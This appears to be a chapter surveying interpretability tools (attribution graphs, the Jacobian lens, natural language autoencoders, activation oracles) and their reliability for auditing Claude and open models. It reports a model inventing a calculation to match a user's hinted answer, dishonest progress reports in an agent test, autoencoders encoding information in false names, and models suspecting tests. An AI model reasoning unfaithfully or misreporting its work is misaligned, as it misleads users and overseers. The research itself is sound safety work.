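In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin" after seeing similar sentences in training.

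The graph contained both routes, one through "Texas" and one direct. In the first, "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, and the word "capital" fed features for saying the name of a capital. Both sets of features then fed features for saying "Austin". The graph also had arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The team fixed their labels and groups before running any tests on the real model. They then changed one group at a time:

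| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

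The last test is the most convincing. The researchers took the "California" features from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, and inserted them while the original prompt still said "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must be able to look up the capital of whatever state its middle layers represent. This explanation is an insight in Sharkey and colleagues' sense because it predicted the result of an experiment nobody had run.

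The test doesn't show how much of the normal answer depends on this route and how much on the shortcut. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an output, so the team had to push them to a negative multiple of their normal strength. They suspect their features capture only part of each step. They sometimes needed an even stronger push when they replaced Texas with something other than a US state. The graph also contained a feature that made "Austin" less likely just when the model was about to write it. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features on other prompts and think these may regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure.

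### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts writing a line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, since it writes one word at a time. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line, such as "like" in a comparison that led up to "rabbit".

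In a random sample of 25 poems, the team inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned ahead in the others, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

Addition is easier to study because researchers can try every case. For two-digit sums, the team could plot when a feature was active across all 10,000 pairs of numbers. For 36 + 59, one group of features represented a sum near 92, and another represented a last digit of 5, because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together these narrow the answer to 95. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have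 given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is not exact.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Without the complete plots, the researchers had misread some of these features. For example, they thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such errors are probably worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

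When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same rough-estimate and last-digit features as before. A model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text and learns to do them by a separate process, so its explanation need not match its method.

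The same gap can affect reasoning that a model writes out before answering. In one prompt, the user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it, but the graph indicated that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's number, the model's working consistently arrived at the new number.

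### Yield and effort

The team was open about how often this works and how long it takes. These are the main figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Prompts on which a graph gave satisfying insight | About a quarter (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Time to understand a graph, when the method works | Usually 1 to 2 hours, plus any follow-up tests |
| Substitute's top choice of next token matches the original's | 50% (18-layer research model) |
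| Error in rebuilding MLP outputs | 11.5% (research model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Estimated computing time to train a transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights | About 3,800 hours on one H100 chip |

The 50% figure comes from a deliberately hard sample, which includes only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The figure also describes the substitute model before it is corrected for a particular prompt.

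If failed graphs take as long to read as successful ones, a success rate of one in four means 4 to 8 hours of reading per insight. This is still much faster than the older approach, in which each mechanism was a separate research project. But these were short prompts, and Anthropic estimated in its summary of the work that even prompts of tens of words took a few hours.

Longer outputs are much harder to explain because each graph covers only one token. For the couplet, the team needed one graph for "rabbit" and another for "like". An answer of 2,000 tokens would need 2,000 graphs, which would take roughly one to two years of full-time work at one to two hours each. Most of those tokens would be uninteresting, but a researcher has to know which ones matter before choosing which to study. Automation could reduce the hours, but it wouldn't combine the separate graphs into one explanation.

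### When the answer depends on attention

Some graphs omit the step that would explain the answer, so studying them for longer doesn't help. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph showed only that this came from the earlier "Sally". It couldn't show why the model attended to that word, because the method freezes attention patterns. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list but didn't show how the model had picked 1945.

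Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. If features describe the stream at both the query and the key position, a head's attention score before the softmax splits into one term for every pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (strength of query feature *i*) × (strength of key feature *j*) × (weight for the pair)

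plus terms for biases and errors. With 100 active features on each side, that is 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions, so researchers sort them and read the largest.

For "Aunt Sally", one group of heads had tagged "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team stopped these heads from matching on the aunt-or-uncle features, the model predicted typical aunts' names instead of repeating "Sally". For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer. The team could change the model's choice by suppressing those features on B and adding them to another option.

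The method also supported an earlier guess about how the model produces opposites. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (big). The March graph had shown "small" features turning into "large" ones, but not how this happened. The later study found that a few attention heads did this when "opposite" features on the query side matched "adjective" features on the key side. When the "opposite" features were suppressed, the model began to offer synonyms of "petit".

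To follow individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs at every layer. As a result, effects that pass through MLP blocks are no longer simple products and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The softmax also makes a head's attention to one position depend on its scores for the others, and the method does not automatically identify why the head ignored those other positions. Outside Anthropic, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into features in two open models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

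The graphs miss more than attention. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a request for malware disguised with scrambled letters and odd capitals, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, and they could not trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to ask why those features were inactive, and so must already know to look for them among millions of others.

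### Parts that compensate

Ablating part of a model can understate how much that part matters, because other parts can compensate. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the output, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%, far less than they expected. Other heads that had done little before took over the copying.

Kamath and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to alter between 3% and 10% of its attention heads. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. Their explanation is that when one head stops attending to a word, a head in a later layer starts attending to it.

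Freezing the rest of the model distinguishes an unimportant part from one that has a backup, but it also creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. It is useful for finding out what a part contributes, but not for removing a dangerous behaviour, because the rest of the model can compensate when it isn't frozen.

### From one prompt to many

Each graph covers only one prompt. A general account would need connections that hold across all prompts. The transcoder's weights supply a candidate connection for every pair of features, but many of these are interference weights, which cannot be identified by their size. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest one-millionth of connections, a substantial share joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

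One way to rank the connections between features is to multiply each connection by a measure of how strongly its two features are active together. For a feature that makes the model name a game, this moved many sensible connections to the top of the list, but the method also hides some real ones. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the measure treats their connection as unused.

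In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic used these filtered connections to explain why two similar features had different effects. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, they found two features that responded to the word "green" and made green-related words more likely. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The connections showed that the second feature fed features for writing colours as web codes such as 00FF00. When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

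The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the model's answer, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given the texts that activate each feature, 0.381 when also given the later features that each one feeds, and 0.355 when the words each one promotes were added as well. The sample is small, and the groups were chosen because their features were hard to tell apart. Still, the first score is close to guessing, which suggests that choosing features to steer by their catalogue labels may be unreliable.

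### When the substitute works differently

An attribution graph depends on the transcoder computing its outputs the same way the real model does, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. Accurate outputs don't guarantee this, because several algorithms can produce the same outputs, as Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) tested transcoders on a network whose mechanism is known. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, handling every number separately. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same method. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training examples. The transcoder learned a new feature, absent from the original network, that recognises this list as a whole and produces the whole answer. Training rewards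 the transcoder for using few active features, and on this list the new feature replaces three others.

The transcoder and the original give the same answer on the repeated list but differ when the input changes slightly. Suppose the new feature's strength is the sum of the first three numbers minus 2. For (1, 1, 1), its strength is 1, and it correctly returns (1, 1, 1). For (0.5, 1, 1), its strength is 0.5, and on its own it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas the original returns (0.5, 1, 1). A graph based on this transcoder would represent each output as depending on all three inputs.

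This suggests training the transcoder to match both the original's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature almost completely. Olah presents the note as preliminary and doubts that a real model's responses should be matched perfectly, because superposition would blur them.

In a language model, nobody knows the right mechanism in advance, so Ameisen and colleagues compared how the substitute and the original responded to the same disturbance. In the 18-layer model, the responses were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew from layer to layer, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains. On a sample of 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation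 of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation.

The cross-layer design also introduces a distortion. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version combined these repeated steps into a few early features. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides the mutual reinforcement, which the real model may rely on.

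### Counting characters in a line

The most thorough of these case studies, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), started from a graph and then replaced it with something simpler. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it has to keep track of length itself. If the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42, an eight-letter word won't fit because it needs nine characters with its space, so the model should start a new line.

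The team first tried patching and probes without a graph and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned from the graph which quantities to probe for, namely the length of the current line, the width of earlier lines, and the number of characters left.

Ten features represented the current line length, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. When the researchers averaged the activations for each length from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve that fitted almost entirely into six dimensions, and each feature covered part of that curve. Another curve represented the maximum line width. Certain attention heads rotated one curve against the other so that they lined up when the current length was a set distance short of the limit. Several heads with different distances together gave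 a good estimate of the space left. When the researchers replaced the position on the first curve with that of a different length, the model changed its decision about breaking the line.

The curves describe the mechanism more simply than dozens of separate features and arrows. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces the "complexity tax" of feature dictionaries. But finding the curves took a lot of researcher time and was possible only because everyone knows what a character count is. A concept such as politeness has no obvious scale to plot. The task also suits the model unusually well, since its training text is full of wrapped lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested open models on the same task and found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines.

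### What one case can establish

A successful case study proves that a mechanism exists, but showing how common it is takes different evidence. The Sacramento test, for example, shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not always recall such facts in one step. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, and also a biased sample, because they chose prompts on which their tools worked. Ameisen and colleagues say they concentrated on behaviour in which attention was not central. Three quarters of the prompts gave no satisfying account, and the model may work quite differently on those. A mechanism could therefore look typical only because it is easier to detect than the others.

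Random samples, like the 25 poems, would help, and so would cases chosen by people who didn't develop the method. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for drawing attribution graphs for open-weight models, so outsiders can now choose their own prompts for those models, but not for Claude.

Selection matters most when the purpose is safety, because the important result is often that a search found nothing. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is using a dangerous mechanism on a given prompt, and that a graph would reveal the mechanism a quarter of the time if it were present. A graph with no trace of it lowers the estimate only to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise conclude that their own method may catch a problem by luck, but that failing to find one should provide very little reassurance.

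## Translating internal states into words

An attribution graph takes hours to read, partly because a researcher has to label and group its features before it makes sense. Feature dictionaries need the same interpretation. Since late 2025, several teams have tried to skip this step with tools that turn an activation directly into words. Some list single words, and the most ambitious write whole paragraphs.

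### The Jacobian lens

An older tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works well near the end of a model. In earlier layers, a concept may lie along a different direction from the one that produces its word at the output, so the resulting list of tokens can be gibberish. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

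The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for what the later layers do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic in July. They measure how a small change in the stream after layer *l* would change the final stream. The result is a table called a Jacobian, in which row *i*, column *j* gives the change in the final stream's number *i* per unit of change in number *j* at layer *l*. They average these tables:

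Jₗ = average of ∂h′/∂hₗ

Here hₗ is the stream after layer *l* at one position, and h′ is the final stream at that position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The lens then scores every token in the vocabulary:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

U stands for the unembedding weights and norm for the usual rescaling step. Researchers read the few tokens with the highest scores.

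A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how it uses the concept in that text. Averaging over many prompts leaves mainly the general tendency. Including later positions also matters, because a model may represent a concept several words before mentioning it, or never mention it.

A small invented example shows the calculation. The stream holds two numbers, the vocabulary has two words, and there is no rescaling. The unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the first number and the score for "the" from the second. Two prompts give the Jacobians [0.2 1.0; 0.6 0.0] and [0.0 0.8; 0.2 0.4], so their average is J = [0.1 0.9; 0.4 0.2]. The activation to interpret is h = (1, 3).

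| Method | Numbers sent to the unembedding | Probability of "spider" | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h = (1, 3) | 12% | 88% |
| J-lens | Jh = (2.8, 1.0) | 86% | 14% |

The later layers carry most of the second number over into the first, and the logit lens does not account for this. The J-lens also gives each word a direction at the middle layer, which for "spider" is the first row of J, (0.1, 0.9).

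*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens varies between models. In two Qwen models, *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that the J-lens picked up an unspoken intermediate fact many layers before the logit lens did. In a Gemma model, both lenses picked it up only near the output. One attempt to reproduce the advantage on GPT-2 failed. The J-lens ranked the right answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers compared, although that test averaged over at most 150 texts.

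### Swapping an unspoken step

A list containing "spider" only suggests that the model is using that concept. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

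On 50 prompts of this kind, with replacements picked at random from the same category, the swap produced the expected answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test applied the same swap, such as France to China, to questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and did likewise for months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

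The swaps might have worked only because the "spider" direction contained a little of "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly, without any intermediate step. To test this, the team also swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports a partial replication on an open Qwen model in one of the invited commentaries that Anthropic published (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). On some of the prompts he checked, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well, so the separation between concept and answer is less clear there.

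At any one position, only about 25 J-lens directions are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as everything that a combination of so few directions can express. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but it had most of the effect in their tests. For 90 prompts, they built a second representation of the hidden concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split this representation into the part inside the J-space, about 10 to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Then they swapped each part separately:

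| What the researchers swapped | Expected answer came first |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions, as before | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the J-space concept held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the outside part works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

### What bypasses the J-space

The team also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared directions for words the model was about to say, since removing those would block the answer. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment and grammar judgements barely changed. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its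 working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results back from the text.

An outside test, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), found a weaker effect. When it removed ten directions in a Qwen model, 64% of the model's answers stayed correct, compared with 97% when it removed the directions of ten random tokens. The directions matter in that model too, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

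Some abilities don't depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

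Line breaking, the subject of the 2025 study of curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also bypasses the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 was only wrapping text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. A researcher who used only the J-lens would have missed the line-breaking mechanism.

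The team thinks the J-space holds information the model may need for any of several purposes, while well-practised computations run without it. They can't yet predict which tasks will use it. This limits the lens as a safety tool, because it might not show a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a decision that Llama-3.1-8B makes without the J-space, which is whether to adopt a value shown in the prompt while doing arithmetic. The model adopted the value 47% of the time. Swapping in the J-space part of the activation from a run that rejected the value left this rate at 45 to 47%, whether that part used 5 directions or 200. Swapping in the rest of the activation reduced the rate to zero.

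Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a theory in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) questioned two parts of the functional comparison, including whether information enters the J-space all at once or not at all, as it does in the brain's workspace. An early draft of the Anthropic paper had not shown this. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model blends of two country names. Activations in early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled sharply on one country or the other.

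Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts was suspiciously many, since human working memory holds three or four items. Further tests showed that many of the 25 are related words for one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. Both results support the claim that the J-space is a small, shared store.

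The theory also predicts that if a model reasons silently with words it is disposed to say, training it to say something when asked should change what it does when nobody asks. The team interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to give reflections grounded in ethical principles. They then tested how it reported progress, without interruptions, after an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but made no difference to the original model. In a second test, which used role-play with a hidden deceptive instruction, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement.

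### What a list of words leaves out

The J-lens can only name concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. For example, "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes getting around this limit by deriving a direction from the text of a candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation. The method still has to generate suitable candidates first.

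The list also leaves out how concepts relate. If it contains "Alice", "Bob" and "betray", it doesn't show who betrays whom. It doesn't show how the model arrived at a concept either, so a researcher who wants the mechanism still needs a circuit method.

In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The early layers may contain nothing the model could put into words yet, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude to cover so many remaining layers. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a later variant that finds some intermediate concepts in earlier layers than the J-lens does, so the J-lens is at least part of the problem. Even in the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get words they can't make sense of, and they haven't measured how often.

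### Natural language autoencoders

Sentences can express phrases and relationships that a word list can't. Two months before the J-lens paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a way to get sentences without telling the tool what to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word's embedding and writes a description of the activation. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from this description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

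An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The team therefore made the first of two training stages a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

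In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and receives more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor continues training at the same time. A penalty for drifting far from the verbalizer's original style helps keep the descriptions readable.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

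FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

A high FVE means that the text contains enough information for this particular reconstructor to identify the activation, not that the text is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can pick out the right activation and still give a false account of what the activation does.

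Some causal evidence suggests that the descriptions capture information the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the "grab it" rhyme test on Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the real activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

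That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made the word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered Claude with the difference, odd answers became more common. The edit didn't name a number, so the description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. But the setup was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Claude's public interface.

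### How much of the description is true

NLAs often make things up, which researchers call confabulation. On a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of such records that the passage didn't name. A judge model found support in the text for 64% of this NLA's claims about themes, 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about other details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for repeated themes and distrusting individual facts.

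Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They gave one judge only the description and asked it questions about the text, and had another compare each claim with the text itself:

| Model under study | Judge picks the real continuation out of ten | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support |
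|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

NLA descriptions are clearly informative, but most of the claims in them have no basis in the text. For a passage giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA produced the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader would correctly learn that the passage is about someone's real name but would come away with the wrong name.

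Some unsupported claims may still describe the model accurately, because they concern words it expects to come next, which the text so far couldn't confirm. But when Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude models. More training didn't make the descriptions more accurate in either case.

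The warm start matters a great deal. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers trained one NLA in the normal way and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, meaning untrue of the text. The normal NLA's share of plausible statements also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%. The model is small and the training set was a fifth of the usual size, so the results may be worse than for Claude. They still show that an NLA can get a good reconstruction score when its text is almost entirely false.

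One reason may be that a few true words carry most of the information. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67.

Reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, but false details survive because they can help. When the same researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start guess, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

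### False names that carry information

A test on Qwen3.6-27B shows how useful false details can be. About 90% of the NLA's specific claims, such as names, numbers and quotations, had no support in the text. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, from about 0.41. Keeping the specifics but rewriting the general content, such as the topic and style, lowered it by only 0.072. Anthropic's released NLAs showed the same pattern more strongly.

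The reconstructor therefore relies most on the part of the description that is least reliable for a human reader. Because the two models train together, "James" can become a code for activations that come from text about Mike. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. But this code would pass their test, because the name "James" stays the same in French.

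Researchers are developing several fixes. The simplest adds a term to the reward that counts how many of the names and numbers in a description occur in the source text. On Qwen3.6-27B, 800 further training steps with this reward raised the share that occur there from 12% to 42%. The FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the false names were evidently not essential for reconstruction. However, the check looks only for exact matches, and more than half of the names and numbers were still missing from the text.

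Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. Ordinary training can fail to reward a description that is true and useful. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left average to (0, 0), which was already the reconstructor's best single guess without the description. Ordinary training therefore gives "horizontal" no reward. With Flow-NLA, if the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to choose right.

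On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information with a smaller increase in confabulation. It still doesn't reward truth directly, so a false phrase can also earn a reward if it helps remove noise.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges descriptions claim by claim and compares the original reconstructor's score with that of an independent one, which could not have learned a private code. The paper favors changing how the model under study is trained, so that its activations are easier to check. That wouldn't help with models that companies have already trained.

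These fact checks work only for claims about the text, which a researcher can compare with the text itself. There is no such record for a claim like "the model suspects a test", and an NLA that gets names right might still be wrong about the model's suspicions. Researchers have to test those claims indirectly, by changing the prompt or the activation and seeing whether the description and the model's behaviour change as expected.

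### Asking questions of an activation

*Activation Oracles* (December 2025) took a more direct approach, training language models to answer arbitrary questions about an activation, such as what language the text is in. The training data includes questions whose answers researchers already know, for example because they wrote the instructions the model was following. It also includes classification tasks and predicting the surrounding text.

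A researcher can ask an oracle directly about the property of interest, but the question also hints at an answer. If someone asks whether the model believes that the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using any information from the activation. An NLA explanation that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%, and that the oracles sometimes produced confident but invented explanations.

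A correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that, as any reader could, which would reveal nothing about how the model interpreted the text. The paper proposes improving the set of training conversations and using activations from several layers and positions. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on a specially fine-tuned model can develop blind spots for particular concepts, in which case an oracle's "no" is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

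### Cost, expressiveness and invention

The more a tool can express, the more it usually costs to run and the more freely it can invent:

| Tool | Output | What it needs first | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one chosen property | Labelled examples | Detects information the model doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | A trained dictionary, then labels | Gaps in the dictionary and poor labels |
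| J-lens | A ranked list of single tokens | Jacobians averaged over 1,000 prompts | Misses automatic processing and longer concepts |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | A model trained on questions and answers | Guesses from the question or the nearby text |
| NLA | A paragraph, with no question | Two models trained together | Invents details |

Using a J-lens takes little storage or computation, even for a very large model. For Kimi K3, each layer's matrix would have about 51 million numbers, and the matrices for all 93 layers would total about 4.8 billion, less than 0.2% of the model's weight count. Once the matrices are available, each readout takes one matrix multiplication and the usual unembedding step.

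An NLA takes far more compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, and covered a single layer. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every position in a 10,000-token text would mean generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for texts much longer than that, and the transcripts in real audits are often longer. Researchers therefore have to choose which positions to describe, and they may choose the wrong ones. When the team described 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's long responses to one safety test, they detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model openly stated it.

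## Controlled tests with planted behaviours and simpler methods
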